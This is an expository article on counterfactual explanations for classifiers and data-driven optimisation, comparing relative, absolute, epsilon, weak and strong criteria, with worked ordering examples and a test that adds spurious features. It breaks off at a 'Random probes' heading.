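# Do counterfactual explanations change relevant features or spurious ones? How to test them, and how relative and absolute criteria differ

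## Counterfactual explanations, sparsity and what makes a feature spurious

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to an automated system would have to differ for the system to give another outcome. If a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, for example, the explanation might be that the same person would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed that organisations give such explanations to the people their software makes decisions about. An applicant could use one to understand the refusal, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. The bank would not have to describe the internal state of a model that may have millions of variables.

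A counterfactual explanation may not change a feature (one item of the input) that the decision should depend on. Income is a sensible basis for a loan decision, but if the software also responds to the last digit of the application number, an explanation that changes that digit can also be valid. Wachter and colleagues accept this. They say a counterfactual describes what a belief or a score depends on, which need not match reality, and give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. We therefore need a test to find out whether a method's explanations mostly change features that matter or features that carry no information.

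The usual definition is a constrained minimisation. Let $x$ be the original input, $h$ the system, $y'$ the outcome the user wanted, and $d$ a measure of distance between inputs. A counterfactual explanation is the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y'.$$

Without the distance, any successful applicant's file would count as an explanation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give essentially this definition, with a general cost of the change in place of the distance, and describe it as still very popular in practice. Wachter and colleagues solved a softer version by minimising $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $f$ is the model's numerical score, and raising $\lambda$ until the score was close enough to the target $y'$. Because this search can get stuck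 in a local minimum, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. According to Artelt and colleagues, most current methods are also heuristics, which return an input with the right outcome but don't guarantee that it is the nearest one.

### Distance and sparse explanations

Three distances come up repeatedly. All of them depend only on the change $\delta = x' - x$:

- The L0 distance is the number of features that change.
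- The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_j |\delta_j|$.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$.

If a counterfactual changes one of an input's three features by 3 and another by 4, its L0 distance from the input is 2, its L1 distance is 3 + 4 = 7, and its L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. A second counterfactual that changes a single feature by 6 has an L0 distance of 1 and L1 and L2 distances of 6. The second is nearer under L0 and L1, but the first is nearer under L2 because squaring penalises large changes more than proportionally. The choice of distance can therefore change the explanation even when the model and everything else stay the same.

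The units matter as well, since the same change in income is 15,000 when measured in pounds and 15 when measured in thousands of pounds. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, roughly the typical gap between that feature and its median in the data. They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts first-year law-school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they looked for the nearest input with an average predicted grade, restricting race to its two recorded values. The explanations changed all five students' earlier grades with a rescaled L2 distance, but none of them with the rescaled L1 distance. For one student with earlier grades of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the L2 explanation changed these to 3.0 and 34, while the L1 explanation changed only the exam score,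 also to 34.

An explanation that changes few features is sparse. *FCx* (2026) measures sparsity with the L0 count and gives the standard reason for wanting it, that fewer changes are easier for the user to interpret. Researchers agree much less on how few changes are few enough. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found that most give no number, and that the numbers others give range from one or two changes to between 8 and 30. It also describes user studies in which people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one. *Features of Explainability* (2022) puts the preferred number at three or four. The pilot study behind *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested simple criteria against a distance that gave features different weights. Only 63% of participants preferred the explanations with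 the smallest plain distance to the weighted alternative, and only 69% preferred those with the fewest changes. The case for sparsity seems reasonable, but it supports keeping the number of changes small rather than minimizing it.

The number of features changed varies widely by method. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) compared existing methods on the Adult data, a standard set of census records. Growing Sphere changed 14 features on average, while DiCE changed about 2.

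Sparsity also doesn't determine which features change. An explanation that changes only the last digit of an application number is as sparse as possible. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists the properties people most often want from counterfactual explanations: a changed outcome, closeness, sparsity, changes a person could actually make, and a result that resembles real data. Many of the measures for these properties conflict. The list does not include a requirement that the changed features carry information about the thing the model predicts.

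### Three meanings of "relevant"

When people say that an explanation should change relevant features, "relevant" can mean at least three things: that the feature is related to the outcome in the world, that the trained model uses it, or that changing it would alter this particular decision.

A made-up example shows how the answers differ. A lender's model adds the applicant's income in thousands of pounds to the last digit of the application number, and approves the loan if the total is at least 45. The digit is random and unrelated to repayment, but the model learned to use it from a chance pattern in a small training set. The input also includes missed rent payments, which predict trouble with repayment, but the model ignores them. One applicant earns £30,000 and another earns £43,000, and both application numbers end in 0.

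| Feature | Related to repayment? | Used by the model? | Can it alone reverse the refusal at £30,000? | Can it alone reverse the refusal at £43,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missed rent payments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last digit | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Whether the digit counts as relevant depends on the criterion. It is unrelated to repayment, but the model uses it. For the applicant on £30,000, changing the digit alone cannot change the decision, because even a 9 would bring the total only to 39. For the applicant on £43,000, a digit of 2 is enough. If £1,000 of income and one step of the digit each count as one unit, that change is as near as a £2,000 raise, so minimising distance does not favour the raise.

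The literature has a more careful version of each question. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) counts a feature as important if it has a statistical relationship with the target, which is the question about the world. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates this from whether the model uses the feature, and treats a feature as irrelevant if the prediction function never depends on it. For the individual decision, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) gives a formal definition of a weak contrastive explanation: a set of features where changing only those features can noticeably change the output. The digit alone is such a set at £43,000 but not at £30,000.

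Even apart from any model, a feature can be uninformative about an outcome in two senses. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a feature that carries no information by itself from one that adds none once all the other features are known. If the outcome is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 otherwise, either toss alone carries no information about it, but both together determine it. Conversely, if a lender records the same income twice, each copy may be informative alone but adds nothing to the other, although a model that averages the two uses both. Suppressor variables are similarly hard to classify, because they are unrelated to the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another feature. An informative feature also need not be a cause. A barometer reading is informative about rain, but adjusting the barometer won't prevent rain.

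As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual explanation that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant to the decision. In the law-school example, the L1 explanations for the three white students left race unchanged. For the same network, the explanations for both Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's scores depended on race.

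Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on its purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, using credit risk and biological discovery as contrasting applications. The same seems right for counterfactual explanations. A refused loan applicant mainly wants to know what would change the lender's answer, even if the reason makes little sense, whereas a biologist wants to learn about cells rather than the quirks of a model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction between features responsible for the label in the data and features that influence the model's prediction. They judge explanations against the model even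 where it relies on spurious correlations, so "change the digit to 2" would count as a correct explanation even though the model is a bad one.

### Spurious features and shortcut features

For testing explanations, a feature is relevant if it carries information about the uncertain outcome. A feature that carries none, such as the last digit, is spurious whether or not the trained model uses it.

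Machine learning papers often use "spurious" in a different sense, for a feature that carries information about the label but isn't a sound reason for it. For example, an image classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which the cows mostly stand on grass and the camels in deserts, and it then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. The background carries information about the label in the training photographs, and probably in most other photographs of cows and camels. "Shortcut feature" is a better name for this. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, includes shortcuts in its formal definition of spurious correlation, which is an association in the data between the label and an attribute that does not predict it.

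*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows how loosely machine-learning papers use the term "spurious correlation". In statistics, it means a correlation that arises without causation, through coincidence or a common cause. Of the 287 machine-learning papers Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 used a causal notion. Papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or is one a human would not use (53), and some gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang also note that "shortcut" is often a synonym for "spurious correlation".

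The distinction matters for testing. A chance association between application digits and repayment fades as the lender collects more loans, but the association between grass and cows persists if the new photographs come from the same kind of source. A model that relies on grass may therefore be making good use of its training data. Showing that a method avoids features of pure noise does not show that it would avoid shortcuts.

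### Decisions computed from past observations

The systems discussed so far are classifiers with a handful of possible outcomes. Many other systems recommend decisions, such as how much stock to order or which route to drive, and can have far too many possible decisions to list. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) extends counterfactual explanations to these systems. In one of its examples, a system recommends a northern route through downtown Los Angeles, but a delivery company would rather take a southern one. The context, meaning the features known when the decision is made, consists of the time of day, the day, the month and four weather measurements. Changing only the time of day, from "midday" to "AM", makes the southern route optimal.

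The systems that Forel and colleagues explain work in two steps. A predictor compares today's context $x$ with the contexts of past observations and gives each observation $i$ a weight $w_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. An optimiser then picks the decision $z$ with the least weighted cost over the past outcomes $y^i$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, c(z, y^i).$$

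This is weighted sample-average approximation, and the general framework comes from Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*.

In a small example, the three past demands for a product are 2, 5 and 8, and the decision is how much to order. The cost is the absolute gap between the order and the demand. If today's context gives the past demands weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, ordering 2 has a weighted cost of 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. The costs of other orders are calculated the same way.

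| Weights on demands 2, 5 and 8 | Cost of ordering 2 | Cost of ordering 5 | Cost of ordering 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **1.8** | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | **1.8** |

The best order is 2 when most of the weight is on the low demand and 8 when most of it is on the high demand. Orders in between need no check, because the weighted cost is linear between consecutive past demands and so reaches its minimum at one of them.

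Predicting demand and ordering that amount gives a worse result. Under the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average demand is 3.8, and ordering 3.8 has a weighted cost of 2.16, compared with 1.8. Bertsimas and Kallus found the same on a larger scale in a simulated shipping problem, where decisions computed from a single predicted value settled at a suboptimal cost however much data they added, because a single value leaves out the remaining uncertainty.

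The context affects the decision only through the weights, so the features that an explanation can change depend on how the predictor produces those weights. If the system recommends 2 and a manager would have ordered 8, an explanation is a nearby context whose weights favour 8. It matters a great deal whether 8 must be the best order of all in that context or only cost no more than ordering 2.

A nearest-neighbour predictor finds the $k$ past contexts closest to today's and gives each a weight of 1/$k$, and all others zero. If $k$ = 5 and three of the five most similar days had a demand of 2, one had a demand of 5 and one had a demand of 8, those demands get weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. *Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) explains that the neighbours approximate the whole distribution of outcomes in similar contexts, whereas ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction only averages them. If the distance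 is unweighted, all features on the same scale count equally towards similarity, including any that are pure noise.

A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the past observations into end groups, called leaves, through a series of yes/no splits, such as whether the temperature was above 20 degrees. Today's context follows the same splits to a leaf, and the past observations in that leaf share the tree's weight equally. The forest then averages these weights over its trees. If a forest has five trees and today's context shares its leaf with just one past observation in each, with a demand of 2 in three trees, 5 in one and 8 in one, the weights are again 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

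Forel and colleagues note that both predictors produce weights that stay constant over whole regions of contexts and then jump. A slightly warmer day, for example, changes the weights only if the temperature crosses a split in some tree. This rules out a common test of relevance, checking whether the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, because almost no tiny change has any effect. An explanation has to change the context enough to cross a boundary.

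Trees are partly protected against noise because training picks splits that separate different outcomes. Bertsimas and Kallus tested this by starting with three informative features and adding more and more uninformative ones drawn from independent normal distributions. The decisions from single trees and forests were largely unaffected, while those from some other predictors got worse. But this result concerns the average cost of the decisions, which can stay low even if a few trees in the forest split on noise. Each of those splits is a boundary that an explanation can cross by changing a spurious feature.

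## Choosing the criterion: better than the current decision, or optimal

Suppose the manager in the ordering example would have ordered 5 units instead of the recommended 2. Forel and colleagues define one type of explanation for contexts where ordering 5 is at least as good as ordering 2, and another for contexts where 5 is the best order.

Let $x$ be the original context, $z^*$ the current decision and $z^{\text{alt}}$ the alternative decision. Let $C(z, x')$ be the weighted cost of a decision $z$ in another context $x'$.

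- A relative explanation is a context $x'$ with $C(z^{\text{alt}}, x') \le C(z^*, x')$. The alternative decision costs no more there than the current decision.
- An absolute explanation is a context $x'$ with $C(z^{\text{alt}}, x') \le C(z, x')$ for every feasible decision $z$. The alternative decision is optimal there, though it may tie with others.

In both definitions, $z^*$ is the decision the system recommended in the original context. A relative explanation therefore doesn't determine what the system would recommend in $x'$, which could be a third decision.

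The same two definitions apply when the cost is averaged over only the worst outcomes instead of all of them. Forel and colleagues also use this measure, called the conditional value-at-risk, and average over the worst 30% of outcomes in their Los Angeles example.

In the three-demand example, let $w_2$, $w_5$ and $w_8$ be the weights on the past demands of 2, 5 and 8. Ordering 2 costs $3w_5 + 6w_8$ and ordering 5 costs $3w_2 + 3w_8$. The relative criterion requires only that ordering 5 cost no more than ordering 2, which means $w_2 \le w_5 + w_8$, or $w_2 \le 0.5$ because the weights add up to 1. The absolute criterion also requires that ordering 5 cost no more than ordering 8, which by the same calculation means $w_8 \le 0.5$.

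With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, ordering 5 costs 2.4 and ordering 2 costs 4.2, so the relative criterion holds. But the absolute criterion fails because ordering 8 costs 1.8, so a manager would be wrong to read this context as "the system would have ordered 5".

Under the relative criterion, it also doesn't matter where the weight goes once it leaves the low demand. Moving 0.1 from demand 2 to demand 5 helps exactly as much as moving it to demand 8, although only the move to demand 5 is evidence for a medium-sized order. Three quarters of all possible combinations of three weights meet the relative criterion, and half meet the absolute one.

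### Which explanations exist, and how far away they are

Every absolute explanation is also a relative explanation. If the alternative decision costs no more than any feasible decision in $x'$, it costs no more than the current decision, which is also feasible there.

Every absolute explanation is also a relative one, so the nearest absolute explanation is at least as far from the original context as the nearest relative one.

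The two can also lie in opposite directions. Imagine that the context is only the temperature in whole degrees, and that the product sells least in mild weather:

| Temperature | Weights on demands 2, 5 and 8 | Cost of ordering 2 | Cost of ordering 5 | Cost of ordering 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or below | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.4 | **1.8** | 3.6 |
| 16 to 19 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **1.8** | 2.4 | 4.2 |
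| 20 or above | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | **1.8** |

If today's temperature is 19 degrees, the nearest relative explanation is 20 degrees and the nearest absolute explanation is 15 degrees. The manager would hear two true statements: "5 beats 2 if it is one degree warmer" under the relative criterion, and "5 is the best order if it is four degrees colder" under the absolute one.

In the experiments by Forel and colleagues, the gap between relative and absolute explanations depended heavily on the decision problem. With a random forest and 200 past observations, the average L1 distance in an ordering problem was 0.27 for relative explanations and 0.82 for absolute ones. In a shortest-path problem, the averages were almost the same, at 0.06 and 0.07.

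No explanation of either type exists if the alternative decision costs more than the current one in every past case, because a weighted average of positive differences is positive whatever the weights. For example, if past demands were 2, 5 and 8, ordering 1 always costs one unit more than ordering 2, so a manager who proposes ordering 1 instead of 2 can't get an explanation. This check needs only the past outcomes, so it works for any predictor that produces weights of this kind.

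Forel and colleagues state this result for an alternative that costs *at least* as much in every past case, which is slightly too strong. Their proof shows that the weighted difference cannot be negative, but it can still be zero, and the relative criterion allows equality. Suppose the northern route was faster than the southern one on all but a few past days, when both took equally long. A context that puts all the weight on those few days is a relative explanation for the southern route. It is also an absolute one if no other route did better on those days. Whether such a context exists depends on the predictor. With ten nearest neighbours, for example, there must be at least ten tied days.

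Ties also matter in the original context. If the alternative decision is already exactly as good as the current one there, the original context meets both criteria and the nearest explanation changes nothing. Forel and colleagues generated their test problems by drawing two contexts at random and using the second to compute the alternative decision. With a forest and 200 observations, ties occurred in 1–2% of the ordering problems and 42% of the shortest-path problems. They attribute this to the decisions being discrete, since different contexts often lead to the same path.

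### Two options and three

The criteria coincide when there are only two options, because the best option is then simply one that is no worse than the other. Yes/no classification has only two options, which is probably one reason the literature on classifiers had little need for the distinction.

Classification fits the same framework if a wrong class has a cost of 1 and the right class has a cost of 0. The weighted cost of a class is then 1 minus the total weight on past cases of that class, so the system picks the class with the most weight. Suppose a lender's system can refuse an application, approve it or refer it to a loan officer, and today's applicant gets weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for these outcomes. A changed application with weights of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 is a relative explanation for approval, because approval now has more weight than refusal. However, the system would refer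 this application to an officer, because referral has the most weight. The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation requires the system to give the outcome the user wanted, so it is the same as the absolute criterion except in how it treats ties.

The absolute criterion requires more comparisons as the number of options grows, while the relative criterion always requires one. One test problem in Forel and colleagues' paper is to find the lowest-cost path from the top left to the bottom right of an 8-by-8 grid, moving only right or down. There are 3,432 such paths, so an absolute explanation has to make one path no worse than 3,431 others, instead of only one other as in a relative explanation.

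### How to compute each type

For the relative criterion, let $\Delta_i = c(z^{\text{alt}}, y^i) - c(z^*, y^i)$ be the extra cost of the alternative decision in past case $i$. The nearest relative explanation solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x')\, \Delta_i \le 0.$$

In the order example, $\Delta_i$ is +3 for the demand of 2 and −3 for the demands of 5 and 8. These numbers don't depend on $x'$, so the program calculates them once in advance. The criterion then becomes one linear constraint on the weights. However complicated the optimisation problem behind the decision is, it affects this constraint only through the $n$ values of $\Delta_i$.

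The harder part is connecting the weights to the context. Forel and colleagues do this with integer programming, in which some variables can only take whole values. Given enough time, the solver finds a solution and proves that no better one exists. For a forest, they use a 0/1 variable for each leaf of each tree, which equals 1 if $x'$ falls into that leaf. The weight of each past observation is a linear function of these variables. For a nearest-neighbour predictor, each past observation has its own 0/1 variable, and the constraints ensure that the $k$ chosen observations lie within some radius of $x'$ and all others lie outside it.

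The absolute criterion is more difficult because the best decision changes with $x'$, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. Forel and colleagues' general method solves the relative problem repeatedly:

1. Find the nearest context that meets the relative criterion and any constraints added so far.
2. Compute the best decision in that context.
3. If the alternative decision costs no more than this best decision, stop.
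4. Otherwise, exclude the region around that context in which all the weights are the same, require the alternative decision to cost no more than the best decision just found, and return to step 1.

In the temperature example, the first pass returns 20 degrees, where the best order is 8. The method then excludes temperatures of 20 and above and requires that an order of 5 cost no more than an order of 8 ($w_8 \le 0.5$). The second pass returns 15 degrees, where the best order is 5, so the search ends.

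The result is the nearest absolute explanation because no step can remove an absolute explanation. All contexts in an excluded region share the same weights, so if the alternative decision is not optimal at one of them, it isn't optimal at any. The added requirement doesn't remove any absolute explanations either, because they all meet it already. This argument requires the weights to be constant over whole regions, as they are for forests and nearest neighbours. In practice, the solver runs the check each time it finds a candidate, so it doesn't have to restart.

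When the decision problem is linear, duality offers a way to avoid the repetition. Suppose that the system minimises $q^\top z$ over all $z$ with $Az \le b$, where the cost vector $q$ depends linearly on the weights. If there is a vector $\mu \le 0$ with $A^\top \mu = q$, then every feasible $z$ satisfies

$$q^\top z = \mu^\top A z \ge \mu^\top b.$$

So $b^\top \mu$ is a lower bound on the cost of every decision. If the alternative decision also satisfies $q^\top z^{\text{alt}} \le b^\top \mu$, nothing can beat it, and $\mu$ certifies that it is optimal. Strong duality guarantees that such a $\mu$ exists whenever the alternative is optimal. The program can therefore add $\mu$ to the variables and search for the context and the certificate together. (Forel and colleagues print the certificate with $A^\top \mu \le q$ and a $\mu$ of any sign. That version is right for problems of the form $Az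 = b$, $z \ge 0$, but not for the form $Az \le b$ that they state.)

In tests on shortest-path problems, repeated solving was faster for forests with many observations. The certificate was faster on average for nearest neighbours, although the ratio of running times varied widely.

The table gives the average time in seconds to find an explanation with 200 past observations, using forests of 100 trees or ten nearest neighbours. Forel and colleagues found the absolute explanations by solving repeatedly, and left out cases with ties.

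| Decision problem | Forest, relative | Forest, absolute | Neighbours, relative | Neighbours, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor (orders for 20 products) | 0.48 | 4.41 | 3.71 | 23.90 |
| Shipments from 4 warehouses to 12 locations | 0.47 | 14.35 | 4.12 | 53.32 |
| Shortest path on an 8-by-8 grid | 1.41 | 5.50 | 24.25 | 141.53 |
| Shortest path on a 4-by-4 grid, conditional value-at-risk | 45.20 | 48.63 | 37.66 | 203.52 |

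For forests and average costs, absolute explanations took about 4 to 30 times as long to compute as relative ones. For forests and the conditional value-at-risk, the two took almost equally long. Even the relative problem is hard in that case, because the single linear constraint is no longer enough and the solver must also track which outcomes are the worst for each decision.

Relative explanations also scaled better. Adding products or enlarging the grid had little effect on their computing time, as expected if the decision problem affects the search only through the numbers $\Delta_i$. In tests with up to 500 features, adding features made the relative search faster, if anything. All of these times would be acceptable for explaining a single decision, so speed is a reason to prefer the relative criterion mainly for large nearest-neighbour problems or for explaining many decisions.

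### Which question each criterion answers

A relative explanation shows when the user's decision would be at least as good as the recommended one. This suits a choice between two fixed plans. For instance, a company deciding whether to replace its traditional route with the system's may have no interest in a third route. Comparing an existing policy with a new one is also the main use Forel and colleagues have in mind.

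An absolute explanation answers the question "When would you recommend my decision?" It is better for users who want to know how the system behaves, or who could change the context to get their decision recommended. Because decisions can tie, even an absolute explanation guarantees only that the system *could* recommend the user's decision.

The two criteria sometimes give the same explanation. In the Los Angeles example, the nearest explanation under both was a change in the time of day, which took 43 seconds to find with the relative criterion and 63 with the absolute one. When the explanations differ, it seems sensible to report the relative one along with the decision that would be best in the changed context. "At 20 degrees, ordering 5 beats ordering 2, but the system would order 8" is much less likely to be misunderstood than the first half alone. The choice of criterion can also affect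 whether an explanation changes spurious features, as it did in Forel and colleagues' newsvendor experiment.

### Epsilon-explanations

Both criteria require the user to propose an alternative decision, and some users only want to know how firm the current one is. Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *CF-OPT*, introduced epsilon-explanations for this purpose. An epsilon-explanation is a context in which the current decision costs at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ more than the best decision. For positive costs, the condition is

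$$(1 + \varepsilon) \min_z C(z, x') \le C(z^*, x').$$

At 20 degrees in the temperature example, ordering 2 costs 4.2 and the best order costs 1.8, so the current decision costs 133% more than the best one. At 15 degrees, it costs only 33% more. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, only the 20-degree day qualifies. $\varepsilon$ has to be above zero, because at zero every context qualifies, including the original.

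Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues apply all three types to systems in which a neural network predicts costs and an optimiser picks the cheapest decision. In their formulas, the relative type is simpler to check because it compares two fixed decisions. The absolute and epsilon types each involve the best decision in $x'$, which the program has to recompute for every candidate.

### Weak, strong and a different "relative"

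The explanations so far change the context and keep the optimisation problem fixed. In *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization*, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2026) instead change the problem's parameters, such as its prices or requirements. The user also names a set of favoured solutions rather than a single decision. For example, a food supplier might ask how far her prices would have to change for an aid agency to buy at least 5% more from her.

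They define three types:

- Under a weak explanation, at least one optimal solution is in the favoured set.
- Under a strong explanation, every optimal solution is in the favoured set.
- Under a relative explanation, some feasible solution in the favoured set costs at most $\alpha$ times the *old* optimal cost, where the user chooses $\alpha$.

If the favoured set contains only one decision, a weak explanation is an absolute explanation in Forel and colleagues' sense, except that the two change different inputs. A strong explanation removes the problem with ties. But neither of the two meanings of "relative" implies the other. Forel and colleagues compare the alternative with the current decision after the change, while Kurtz and colleagues compare it with a fixed number from before the change.

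The order example shows this if we treat the weights as the parameters that may change. Ordering 2 originally cost 1.8, and the favoured set contains only the order of 5. The columns of the table are four possible new sets of weights on the demands of 2, 5 and 8.

| Type of explanation | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative (Forel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
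| Absolute, or weak | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong | No | Yes | No | No |
| Epsilon, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relative (Kurtz and colleagues), with $\alpha$ = 1 | No | No | No | Yes |

In the last column, ordering 5 costs 1.65, less than the old 1.8, but ordering 2 now costs only 1.35. In the second column, ordering 5 is the unique best decision but costs 2.4, so it fails the fixed threshold unless $\alpha$ is at least 4/3. In the third column, ordering 2 and ordering 5 tie, which is enough for a weak explanation but not for a strong one.

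An example in a preprint with the same title, by Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), shows how weak a relative explanation can be. An agency buys 1,750 grams of wheat from one supplier for 5,250. A second supplier sells nothing and asks which price changes would let her sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative explanation with $\alpha$ = 1 cuts her *wheat* price from 500 to 29.1 per 100 grams. A basket with her beans, her rice and a lot of her cheap wheat then costs 5,250, as the criterion requires. But the cheapest basket is now 1,750 grams of her wheat alone, for about 509, so the agency would still buy no beans or rice. The old basket still costs 5,250 because the first supplier's prices don't change, so Forel and colleagues' relative criterion would accept this explanation too.

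The published paper by Kurtz and colleagues compares all three types on food-aid data for Syria. In one test, prices had to change so that the optimal basket contained no milk or wheat. The relative explanation was a 22.4% cut in the price of one product, a wheat-soya blend, and took 0.2 seconds to find. The weak explanation combined a 19.3% rise in the wheat price with an 18.3% cut in the price of the blend, and took 2.8 seconds. The strong explanation was nearly identical, with a 19.6% rise for wheat, but took 566 seconds. When nutritional values could also change, the relative explanation took about a second, while the searches for the other two reached the ten-minute limit without proving that they had found the nearest explanation.

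Finding the nearest explanation of any of these three types is strongly NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance, even when all the numbers involved are small. The relative type becomes tractable under additional assumptions, mainly that the parameters of different products can vary independently within bounded ranges and that the distance has a suitable form. Under these assumptions, finding relative explanations for a standard collection of linear problems took about as long as solving the original problems.

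For the weak and strong types, a nearest explanation may not exist. In a small example from the preprint, the system minimises $x$ subject to $ax = a$ and $x \ge 0$, and $a$ is currently 0, so the solution is $x = 0$. For any positive $a$, however small, the solution jumps to $x = 1$. If the user wants $x$ to be at least 1, every positive change in $a$ works, so there is no smallest one.

### Decisions that must be whole numbers

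Many decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to open a clinic in a district. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies weak and strong explanations for these decisions. In its smallest example, three items have costs 1, 2 and 2 and sizes 1, 3 and 2, and the system must choose the cheapest set with a total size of at least 3. It picks the second item alone. Suppose the sizes of the second and third items can change in whole-number steps, and a user asks what would lead the system to choose the third item.

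Raising the third item's size from 2 to 3 is enough for a weak explanation, because either the second or the third item alone then reaches the required size at a cost of 2. Also reducing the second item's size from 3 to 2 gives a strong explanation, because only the third item is then large enough by itself. The nearest strong explanation is therefore twice as far away as the nearest weak one.

For problems of this kind, Engelhardt and colleagues prove that merely deciding whether a weak or strong explanation exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even when only one constraint can change. This class is at least as hard as NP and, most researchers believe, harder. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, but checking a proposed explanation here means showing that no feasible decision does better, which is itself a hard integer problem. Engelhardt and colleagues' exact algorithms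 found optimal explanations for problems with up to 40 items in a few hours.

Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, give up the guarantee to gain speed. Their method samples many changed versions of the problem and solves each one with and without the user's requirement. It compares the two costs to label each version as a weak explanation or not, then trains a decision tree on the labels. Each split tests whether a particular solution would be feasible under the changed parameters, because the nearest explanations lie where some solution is just about to become feasible or infeasible. The method then finds the point nearest the original problem in the parts of the tree labelled as explanations, and tries to move it closer. On knapsack and facility-location problems, it found good explanations much faster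 than the available alternatives. The same comparison of costs can confirm that a result is a valid weak explanation, but not that it is the nearest.

### Decisions that change the uncertainty

The order examples all assume that demand doesn't depend on how much the manager orders. That assumption fails for a firm choosing where to open shops, because the locations affect where customers go. *Relative Explanations for Contextual Problems with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger, 2025) extends relative explanations to this case. As in Kurtz and colleagues' work, the user gives a set of acceptable decisions, and the threshold is a multiple of the old result. A changed context is an explanation if some acceptable decision earns at least $\alpha$ times the reward that the original decision earned in the original context.

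The single linear constraint of Forel and colleagues requires judging both decisions against the same weighted outcomes, so it doesn't apply when each decision produces its own distribution of outcomes. The resulting problem is non-convex. Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger add a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The penalty steers the search towards contexts that disturb customers' behaviour as little as possible, and it also shortened the computing time in their experiments.

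## Adding spurious features and checking what the model does with them

With real data, nobody has a reliable list of the features that matter, so there is nothing to compare an explanation's changes with. Stefanowski notes that researchers have no clear guidelines for judging counterfactual explanations beyond checking that they are valid. One way round this is to add features that carry no information by construction. The test then has seven steps:

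1. Choose a decision problem and establish which of its features are relevant.
2. Add spurious features to every past observation.
3. Retrain the model on the enlarged data.
4. Check whether the retrained model uses the spurious features.
5. Generate explanation tasks, each with an original context and an alternative decision.
6. Search for an explanation for each task.
7. Measure how much of each change falls on the relevant features.

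A simulated problem is the safest choice for step 1, because the tester writes the rule that turns features into outcomes and so knows which features matter. Real data is more realistic, but the tester then knows for certain only that the added features are spurious. Something is wrong if explanations mostly change the added features, but they may still be changing spurious features if they mostly change the original ones, since some of those may be as uninformative as the last digit of an application number.

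The number of added features matters too, because even a search that picked features at random would rarely change a single spurious feature among 100 relevant ones. Forel and colleagues added two spurious features to a newsvendor problem with two relevant ones.

The model must be retrained because it can't use columns that weren't in its training data. Keeping the settings a practitioner would use, such as tree depth, also makes sense because they affect how much noise the model picks up. For step 6, a search guaranteed to find the nearest explanation is preferable because a bad result then can't be due to the search stopping early.

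### Random probes

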